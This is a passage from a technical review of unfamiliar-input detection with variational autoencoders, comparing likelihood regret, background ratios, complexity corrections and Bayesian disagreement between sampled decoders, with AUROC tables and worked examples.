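2. Copy the encoder and adjust its weights for 100 steps to raise this one image's ELBO, keeping the decoder fixed.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the adjusted encoder.
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second. A large gain marks the image as unfamiliar.

A second version adjusts only the mean and standard deviation of the image's code distribution, for 300 steps. It did slightly worse in most tests.

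Likelihood regret and parameter uncertainty rest on the same idea, that training determines the networks well near familiar images and poorly elsewhere. But likelihood regret keeps the decoder fixed, so the true likelihood p(x|θ) cannot change. The ELBO equals the true log-likelihood minus the encoder's error, so any gain in the ELBO must be a reduction in that error. For example, if an image has a true log-likelihood of −230 nats and its ELBO rises from −250 to −235, the encoder's error has fallen from 20 nats to 5. Importance sampling with unlimited codes would give the same likelihood before and after, and the regret would be zero.

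Regret therefore measures how badly the encoder handles an image, and its calculation involves no other decoder that fits the training data. It is closest to the paired version of Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's method, in which differences between encoders add to the disagreement. But their sampled encoders all have to work on the training images, whereas the regret calculation does not penalise an adjusted encoder for failing on them.

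Refitting the decoder as well ruins the score. On Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, the AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.124 when Xiao and colleagues refit both networks, and to 0.189 when they refit only the decoder. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, refitting both gave 0.195. They attribute this to overfitting, since a decoder with so many weights can learn almost any single image.

The numbers fit that explanation. If every image ended up with about the same likelihood after refitting, each image's gain would depend only on its starting likelihood, and the score would rank images just as the original likelihood does. The likelihood's AUROCs on the two pairs were 0.201 and 0.193. Random noise does not fit this pattern, presumably because the decoder cannot learn the noise in 100 steps. The retraining gain that Choi, Yoon and colleagues approximate avoids the problem by keeping all N training images in the objective,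 so the decoder cannot change freely to suit one image.

On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, regret reached an AUROC of 0.875 with a VAE whose likelihood was strongly inverted. Glazunov and Zarras's standard deviation score reached 0.925 on the same pair, but with a VAE whose likelihood was nearly uninformative, so the higher figure does not establish that sampling decoders works better. When Xiao and colleagues changed the weight on the KL penalty, regret's AUROC stayed between 0.835 and 0.873. Model size affected it more. The AUROC was 0.790 for a VAE with four times as many channels, because that VAE had overfitted its training photographs and its encoder did worse on new photographs of the same kind.

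### Correcting the likelihood with a second model

Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections also start with one trained VAE. They adjust its likelihood for an image by subtracting the value another fixed model assigns to that image, but they don't measure how the likelihood would change under other weights.

For Ren and colleagues' ratio, the second model trains on copies of the training images in which random values have replaced some of the pixels. The damage is meant to hide the object while leaving the background statistics. The score is

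log p(x|θ) − log p(x|θ_background)

and a low value marks an image as unfamiliar. Serrà and colleagues' correction needs no second network. It uses L(x), the length in bits of the losslessly compressed image file, and computes

−log₂ p(x|θ) − L(x)

A high value means that the VAE finds the image harder to encode than its simplicity would suggest.

Xiao and colleagues tested both with the same VAE architecture they used for their own score. The table gives AUROCs for the version of regret that adjusts the whole encoder and for compression with PNG.

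| Familiar vs unfamiliar | Log-likelihood | Likelihood regret | Background ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | 0.201 | 0.988 | 0.924 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.265 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.447 | 0.641 |
| CIFAR-10 vs constant colours | 0.258 | 0.974 | 0.470 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 vs random noise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
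| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.924 | 0.936 | 0.524 |

The complexity correction beat regret on simple images (house numbers and constant colours) but failed on noise, where the plain likelihood was perfect. Kim and Yoon still describe this pattern in 2026, with likelihood-based scores often getting worse when unfamiliar images have either less or more entropy than familiar ones. Regret had no comparable failure in these tests, although it was only moderately useful on faces.

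Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure on noise to the narrow range of a VAE's likelihoods, which lets differences in file size dominate. Their published averages make this explanation hard to check. Independent uniform pixel values have an entropy of 8 bits each, so no model can average fewer bits than that. Yet the VAE's figure for noise is 5.98 bits per dimension, which would be possible only if the colour channels shared their random values or the figure is really in nats. If the complexity score also mixed nats with bits, that error would account for part of its failure. It would not explain the score's weakness elsewhere, such as its result of 0.518 against CIFAR-10 with a Glow trained on SVHN.

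How well the background ratio works depends on how the researcher damages the training images. Choi, Yoon and colleagues trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CelebA faces at nine brightness levels, from 0.2 to 1.8 times normal. With random pixel replacement, the ratio's AUROC rose from 0.010 on the darkest faces to 0.870 on the brightest. With blurring, it fell from 0.941 to 0.004. The AUROC of their gradient score stayed between 0.774 and 0.976. A researcher who tested only dark faces would have chosen blurring, and the detector would then have accepted almost every bright face.

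### Cost per image

The table compares the approximate work for one test image, assuming 100 codes per likelihood estimate and a backward pass that takes twice as much computation as a forward one.

| Method | Models to train | Approximate cost of scoring one image, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 sampled decoders | One long sampling run | 20,000 |
| Likelihood regret | One VAE | 500 |
| Background ratio | Two VAEs | 200 |
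| Complexity correction | One VAE | 100, plus file compression |
| Gradient score | One VAE | 3 |

The gradient score requires computation before use, because estimating a diagonal F from the training data takes a separate gradient for every training image. Ordinary software returns only the sum over a batch, so *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* processed the images one at a time.

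Pass counts also understate how long regret takes, because its 100 adjustments have to run one after another, while a graphics card can decode many codes at once. Xiao and colleagues still measured less than 0.3 seconds per image for regret, about as long as their importance-sampling estimate of one likelihood. At that speed, evaluating 200 sampled models in turn would take about a minute per image.

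## Where disagreement between models fails to track unfamiliarity

The approximate variance of an image's log-likelihood across plausible models is (1/N) gᵀF⁻¹g, where N is the number of training images. With a hundred times as many training images, the standard deviation falls to a tenth, however strange the image is. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior over parameters shrinks to a point and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty must measure something other than unfamiliarity. They call this shrinking "posterior collapse", but VAE researchers use that name for codes that carry no information about the image, so "posterior concentration" is a less ambiguous term.

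### More training data, less disagreement

Li and colleagues tested the argument on a classifier. They trained one linear layer to sort images into airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then used a Laplace approximation to estimate a distribution over the weights of that layer only. They averaged the predictions over this distribution and scored each image by its highest class probability, with a low score marking the image as unfamiliar. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the result for a single best-fitting layer.

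The result does not carry over directly to VAEs, because its score, the highest class probability, mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Once the posterior is narrow, averaging over models barely changes the prediction, and the score becomes that of a single classifier. A score that uses only the differences between models can still rank inputs in the same order when all the differences shrink. In the earlier Gaussian example, a hundred times as much data left the AUROC unchanged and only made the old cut-off too high. Resetting the cut-off requires only familiar images held out of training.

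But the differences between models can also shrink until estimation noise hides them. Suppose that, with 60,000 training images, the true standard deviation of the log-likelihood across models is 4 nats for a familiar image and 8 for an unfamiliar one. Suppose also that each estimate has independent noise of 1 nat because it uses a limited number of latent codes.

| Training images | True spread, familiar | True spread, unfamiliar | Measured spread, familiar | Measured spread, unfamiliar |
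|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 4 | 8 | 4.12 | 8.06 |
| 6 million | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 600 million | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.001 | 1.003 |

With 200 models, a measured standard deviation has a relative error of about 5%. The detector could still usually distinguish 1.08 from 1.28, but not 1.001 from 1.003. Using more codes per estimate would reduce the noise, but the computation required would grow with the training set.

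Density models also partly avoid the objection, because the logarithm of a probability can stay uncertain while the probability converges. Suppose a corner pixel is black in all N training images, and let r be the probability that it is white. With a uniform prior, the posterior for r is proportional to (1 − r)ᴺ, which narrows towards zero as N grows. But the standard deviation of log r stays at about 1.28 nats, whether N is 600 or 60 million. For a pixel that is white in half the images, the standard deviation of log r is about 1/√N, or 0.004 nats at N = 60,000. The models therefore keep disagreeing about an image with a white corner long after they agree about familiar images.

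The prior affects how long this disagreement lasts. With a standard Gaussian prior on the pixel's logit, log[r/(1 − r)], the standard deviation of log r falls only from about 0.32 nats at 60,000 images to 0.27 at 6 million. In a VAE, the pixels also share weights, so this example doesn't show how far a real decoder would behave this way. The disagreement is also least useful for the images whose likelihoods are most misleading. An image with many white pixels in places that are always black gets a very low likelihood anyway, whereas a digit wrongly gets a high likelihood from a clothing model partly because most of its pixels are black.

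In existing experiments, posterior concentration had not erased the signal at ordinary training-set sizes. Glazunov and Zarras's standard deviation score reached an AUROC of 0.996 on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, and Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images. Measuring a Bayesian VAE's AUROC at several training-set sizes would test the objection much better than a single good result at one size.

Bayesian methods appear to help classifiers when data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits and sampled 500 models from each approximate posterior. With 500 digits and Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar set, the entropy of an ordinary classifier's prediction had an AUROC of 0.524, compared with 0.831 for the entropy of the averaged Bayesian prediction and 0.816 for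 mutual information, which measures only disagreement. These results fit Li and colleagues' view that parameter uncertainty is most useful with little data, but the largest training set had only 5,000 images, so the results don't show whether the advantage fades with more data.

### Uncertain weights that change nothing

Directions in weight space that the data never constrain help a detector only if moving along them changes the likelihood of some image, as the earlier discussion of redundant weights showed. This limits the usual reply to concerns about posterior concentration, which is that a large network has such directions and so its posterior never shrinks to a point.

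Rügamer measured uncertainty in a network's weights separately from uncertainty in its output. He generated data from a network with five inputs and five hidden units, fitted Bayesian networks to between 64 and 16,384 examples, and sampled their posteriors. When the fitted network had the same width as the true one, the variance of its output vanished as the data grew, while the total variance of its weights stayed constant. Among samples with only one ordering of the hidden units, the variance of the weights vanished too, so all the remaining uncertainty was about the order of the units. In wider networks, the weights were also uncertain because several units could combine in different ways to do what one unit did in the true network.

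This is a serious problem for the reply, but the proof behind it assumes that the training inputs fill a region of the input space. Rügamer's inputs were Gaussian in all five directions, whereas photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. For example, if the function is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and every training input has x₂ = 0, no amount of such data constrains w₂, so the variance of the output at (0, 1) stays at its prior value. Here the unconstrained weight does change the function, but only away from the training data, which is what a detector needs.

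For a VAE, the example applies more naturally to the encoder than to the decoder. The encoder takes images as input, and the data give no information about a weight attached to a pixel that is always black. But the true likelihood does not depend on the encoder. The decoder takes codes as input, and the encoder's noise spreads those codes over a region of the latent space. The decoder is therefore closer to Rügamer's setting, except in parts of the latent space that few training images reach. If decoders still disagree after training on large datasets, the disagreement most plausibly comes from those parts, although Rügamer's theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, not deep decoders.

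### The odds that an image came from elsewhere

Li and colleagues also object to using density for detection at all, even with a perfect model. A user wants to know how probable it is that an input came from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule,

odds(unfamiliar | x) = [p(x|unfamiliar) / p(x|familiar)] × prior odds

and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar values follow N(0,1) and unfamiliar values follow N(2,1). The ratio of the densities is then exp(2x − 2). The points x = 2 and x = −2 have the same density under the familiar distribution, but with even prior odds, the first is about 7 times more likely to be unfamiliar than familiar, and the second is about 400 times more likely to be familiar.

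They then fit the model N(μ,1) to the familiar data and threshold its likelihood. The best fit is μ = 0, but detection is best as μ goes to minus infinity, where the KL divergence from the true distribution goes to infinity. A model with a very negative μ gives lower likelihoods to larger values, so it ranks inputs by x alone, in the same order as the true odds. Computing the AUROCs shows how much the choice of μ affects detection, and what happens if the unfamiliar values lie on the other side.

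| Fitted mean μ | KL divergence from the familiar data (nats) | AUROC against N(2,1) | AUROC against N(−2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.921 | 0.145 |
| −∞ | ∞ | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The wrong model gains 0.066 if the unfamiliar values lie where its user expects, and loses far more if they lie on the opposite side. A user who doesn't know which side they lie on does best with the correct model. The example therefore proves that density is not the best score against a known alternative, but not that it is a bad choice when the alternative is unknown, as it is for VAE detectors.

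Disagreement does no better than density here. If the mean is the unknown parameter, the standard deviation of the log-likelihood across plausible models depends only on the distance from zero, and its AUROC is also 0.855 on either side. Like the density ratio, a disagreement score is unchanged by Le Lan and Dinh's re-encodings, but it does not estimate the odds.

Their experiments on real images are more convincing than the toy example. Li and colleagues modelled a network's ImageNet features with one Gaussian per class, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. The fit to familiar images got worse at every step, while detection of unfamiliar ones got better. They also trained normalizing flows of several sizes on CelebA faces and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar. The flows with the worst fit did badly, but beyond a certain point,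 better likelihoods came with lower AUROCs.

One reason may be that a good density model captures distinctions that do not matter for detection. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats each make up half of the data and the breeds within each species are equally common, a model that distinguishes breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability it gives each cat breed. Dogs then look much stranger than cats, although they are just as common.

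The same example shows a problem with using disagreement between models to detect out-of-distribution inputs. With a million training images, each cat breed has 50,000 and each dog breed has 500. The standard deviation of a breed's estimated log-frequency is about 0.0045 nats for cats and 0.045 for dogs, so plausible models disagree ten times as much about dogs. Epistemic uncertainty is higher for rare inputs, even when they belong to the training distribution. A user may still want these inputs flagged, for instance so that a person can check them.

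Li and colleagues recommend methods that directly estimate the probability that an input comes from a different source than the training data. These methods need examples of unfamiliar inputs, and their test shows how much the choice of examples matters. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. It put bottles and cans in the third class, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes. A VAE detector doesn't need such examples, but it measures disagreement between models, which is less useful than the probability of a different source.

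### Models that make the same mistake

All the models sampled from one posterior have the same architecture, output distribution and prior. If no setting of the weights represents the true distribution, sampling more settings does not help. D'Angelo and Henning note that a distribution over weights leaves out uncertainty about whether the model family contains the true distribution, and they assume for their analysis that it does.

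Disagreement between models can completely fail to flag an impossible input. Suppose each training image has two pixels, which are either both black or both white with equal frequency. The model treats the pixels as independent and learns a separate probability of white for each. After 10,000 images, every plausible model gives all four combinations a probability of about 0.25, including the two that never occur. The standard deviation of the log-probability across the models is about 0.014 nats for both matching and mismatched pairs. Neither the likelihood nor the disagreement distinguishes the impossible pairs from the real ones, and more data only reduces the disagreement.

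A VAE can represent the match through its latent code. But its decoder usually treats the pixels as independent given that code, so every sampled decoder misses any structure the code doesn't capture.

Different kinds of model can share a bias. Li and colleagues report that a Diffusion Transformer, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, has the same bias towards local pixel correlations that Kirichenko and colleagues found in normalizing flows. Its training loss failed badly as a score for unfamiliarity on images of textures, although it did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals from another collection. When Li and colleagues added noise to the textures, the model often reconstructed them accurately despite never having trained on them. Twenty such models with different weights might all do the same, and so show little disagreement about these unfamiliar images.

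Models with different architectures would share fewer mistakes, but they would also disagree for reasons unrelated to unfamiliarity. If one architecture fits the training data 50 nats per image better than another, their log-likelihoods will differ on familiar images too. Subtracting each model's average log-likelihood on held-out familiar images would remove that constant gap, but not the differences in which familiar images each architecture fits poorly.

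### What the prior decides

The prior also shapes every sampled model, and D'Angelo and Henning's work on kernels showed that it can leave a network's uncertainty unrelated to where the training data lie. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, had already found this mismatch in finite ReLU networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They chose that method to keep approximation error small, so better sampling would probably not have fixed the problem. They acknowledge that limited computing power restricted them to low-dimensional problems.

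The formula for a Gaussian process shows why the RBF kernel suits detection better. The posterior variance at a new input x\* is

k(x\*, x\*) − Σᵢ βᵢ k(x\*, xᵢ)

where the weights βᵢ depend on x\* and the training inputs xᵢ. With the RBF kernel, the first term is the same for every input, so uncertainty starts equally high everywhere before observations reduce it nearby. With a ReLU network, the starting uncertainty already differs from one input to another.

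D'Angelo and Henning contrast the RBF kernel, which starts with equal uncertainty for all inputs, with normalized generative models, whose training often starts from a random probability distribution. For a VAE, the corresponding starting point would be the disagreement between untrained decoders drawn from the prior. There is no reason to expect this disagreement to be equally high for all images. For example, if untrained decoders already agree about plain images, training them on images of clothing need not make them disagree about plain ones.

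The weight prior can matter as much as the architecture. D'Angelo and Henning sampled the same network under two Gaussian priors, one with a variance that shrinks as the layers get wider and one with a fixed variance. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly. A user with only familiar data could not have used the fit to choose between them.

One could instead choose a prior over functions that has the right behaviour and then find a weight prior that matches it. Existing methods enforce the match on a chosen set of inputs and do not guarantee it elsewhere. Including unfamiliar images in that set would require knowing in advance what they look like.

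D'Angelo and Henning also looked at images, using pairs of MNIST digits and exact inference for an infinitely wide ReLU network. The most uncertain familiar digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain Fashion-MNIST image, which shows only that the two groups overlap. The points of lowest uncertainty were not necessarily images of digits, which is more worrying.

That finding suggests a test that needs no unfamiliar dataset. D'Angelo and Henning propose drawing samples from the regions where a model is most certain and checking whether they resemble the training data. For a Bayesian VAE, one could start from random noise and change the pixels step by step to reduce disagreement between the sampled decoders. If the search ended at pictures of clothing, that would be good evidence that the detector works. In the high-dimensional Gaussian example, the same search would end at the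 origin.

In a blog post on Bayesian neural networks, Gelada and Buckman worry about nearly the opposite of posterior concentration. A large network can fit a training set perfectly together with any number of wrongly labelled extra examples. Such a network fits the correct training data just as well as a network that generalises. If the prior gives the two networks similar probabilities, the posterior does too, and no amount of training data reduces the uncertainty about new inputs. They call such a prior "generalization-agnostic".

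The equivalent in a VAE would be a decoder that gives high likelihoods to the training images and low ones to new images of the same kind. If the posterior contained many such decoders alongside good ones, the sampled models would disagree about every new image, familiar or not. The models sampled in the experiments didn't behave this way, since they usually disagreed much less about held-out clothing than about digits, but samples from the exact posterior still might. Gelada and Buckman suggest that Bayesian networks may work because approximate inference never gets close to the exact posterior, though they label this part of their post pure speculation.

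*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* defends Bayesian methods by arguing that their distinguishing feature is averaging over models, not the prior. This is a reasonable defence of averaged predictions, but it is less helpful for detecting unfamiliar inputs from disagreement between models, because averaging the likelihoods did not correct the inversion and the differences between models depend directly on which models the prior allows.

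Most Bayesian networks give all weights independent Gaussian priors of equal width, with little justification. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* questions whether these priors reflect anyone's beliefs. It found strong spatial correlations in the weights of trained convolutional networks and heavy-tailed weights in fully connected ones, and building these patterns into the prior improved image classification. Raina and Schmah also used prior knowledge, centring their prior for CIFAR-10 on weights already trained on ImageNet. With 5,000 training images, their best score came from a Bayesian classifier, but that classifier used the largest of the averaged logits instead of the disagreement between models, so the result supports informative priors more than disagreement.

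### Spread that comes from the estimate

Repeated estimates of an image's likelihood differ even when the weights stay fixed. With K codes, the standard deviation of the estimated log-likelihood is roughly

√[(E[w²]/E[w]² − 1)/K]

where w is the reweighted term p(x|z,θ)p(z)/q(z|x,φ) and the approximation holds while the result is small. Suppose the code has ten dimensions and the encoder gets the width of the code distribution right but misses its mean by δ standard deviations in each dimension. The ratio E[w²]/E[w]² is then exp(10δ²). With 100 codes, an error of δ = 0.1 gives a spread of 0.03 nats, and an error of δ = 0.5 gives 0.33 nats.

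If the encoder is five times less accurate on unfamiliar images, the estimates for those images are about ten times noisier, even with no uncertainty about the weights. A detector based on the standard deviation could separate familiar from unfamiliar images using this noise alone. Using 10,000 codes instead of 100 would cut both spreads to a tenth and leave the ranking the same, so we can't tell from a high AUROC where the spread comes from.

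A control experiment could test whether the disagreement scores reflect differences between models or only noise in the likelihood estimates. It would keep one sampled model's weights fixed, estimate each test image's log-likelihood 200 times with fresh latent codes, and compute the same scores as for 200 models. If the AUROC is just as high, sampling the weights has added nothing. A fuller version would repeat the estimate several times for every model and subtract the average variance within models from the total variance, leaving the variance due to differences between models.

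The control can miss an extreme version of the encoder error in the earlier two-code example. If the code that explains an image comes up only once in a million draws from the encoder, 200 estimates with 50 codes each would probably all miss it and agree closely on a likelihood that is far too low. Refitting the encoder to the image would expose this case. If the decoders share one encoder, scoring them all on the same codes would also help, because similar decoders would then make similar errors.

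Yong and colleagues use the variance over latent codes from a single trained VAE, which closely resembles the control. Their AUROC of 0.982 on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST nearly matches the 0.996 that Glazunov and Zarras reached with 200 sampled decoders, so good results on this pair are weak evidence that parameter uncertainty is useful.

For colour images, however, the variance over codes scored 0.051 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, while the standard deviation across sampled decoders scored 0.925. Randomness in the codes seems unlikely to explain the score of 0.925, although the models differed and Yong and colleagues did not estimate the full likelihood.

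Glazunov (2025) returns to this issue in *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, his dissertation at Delft University of Technology. One chapter has a section on "disentangling the variation and the Bayesian inference", and its supplement covers variation scores for both classical and Bayesian VAEs. A classical VAE has only one setting of the weights, so comparing the two can help show how much the Bayesian inference contributes.

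### Holes in the latent space

Glazunov's dissertation also moves from parameter uncertainty to inductive bias, the assumptions built into a model that determine how it treats inputs unlike its training data. In an early chapter, Glazunov calls the results of the experiments with sampled decoders promising. The next chapter is about what properties the encoder, decoder and latent space should have. Glazunov studies compact latent spaces, meaning closed and bounded ones such as the surface of a sphere, and networks whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes.

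His main finding, on which he bases a new detection score, is that unfamiliar images tend to land in "holes", regions of the latent space that the training images leave empty. A one-dimensional example shows why the prior alone would not reveal a hole. Suppose the encoder places half the training images near −1 and half near 1, and sends an unfamiliar image to 0. Under the standard Gaussian prior, 0 is the most probable code, even though it lies in a gap between the two groups. To detect the gap, a score has to compare the code with those of the training images.

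Holes could also explain why sampled decoders disagree. Training rarely includes codes from holes, so the data only weakly constrain the decoder's output there, and different plausible decoders can produce different images. If this is the main source of disagreement, one encoder and a map of the empty regions could replace 200 decoders. The two methods would give different results if the architecture forced all decoders to fill a hole in the same way, because the decoders would then agree on the output even though the code lies in a hole.

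An unfamiliar image causes the reverse problem when its code falls among those of familiar images. Li and colleagues found this kind of overlap in a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, whose features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. A detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of only 0.537. Training didn't require the classifier to learn what separates dogs from cats. A VAE's codes should keep more detail because the model has to reconstruct its input, but it too learns only the details that help with training images.

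Even when decoders produce nearly the same reconstruction of an unfamiliar image, their likelihoods can differ enough to detect it if the reconstruction is poor. With a Gaussian output of standard deviation σ, shifting a reconstructed pixel by a small amount e changes the log-likelihood by about e(x − x̂)/σ², where x̂ is the reconstructed value. The same small difference between decoders therefore changes the log-likelihood five times as much at a pixel where the reconstruction error is five times larger. This does not help when the VAE reconstructs unfamiliar images well, as Yong and colleagues suspected their colour models did.

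Glazunov reports that adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered to make a network fail, also tend to fall into the holes. He combines this observation with further measurements in an algorithm that separates familiar images, unfamiliar images and two types of adversarial image.
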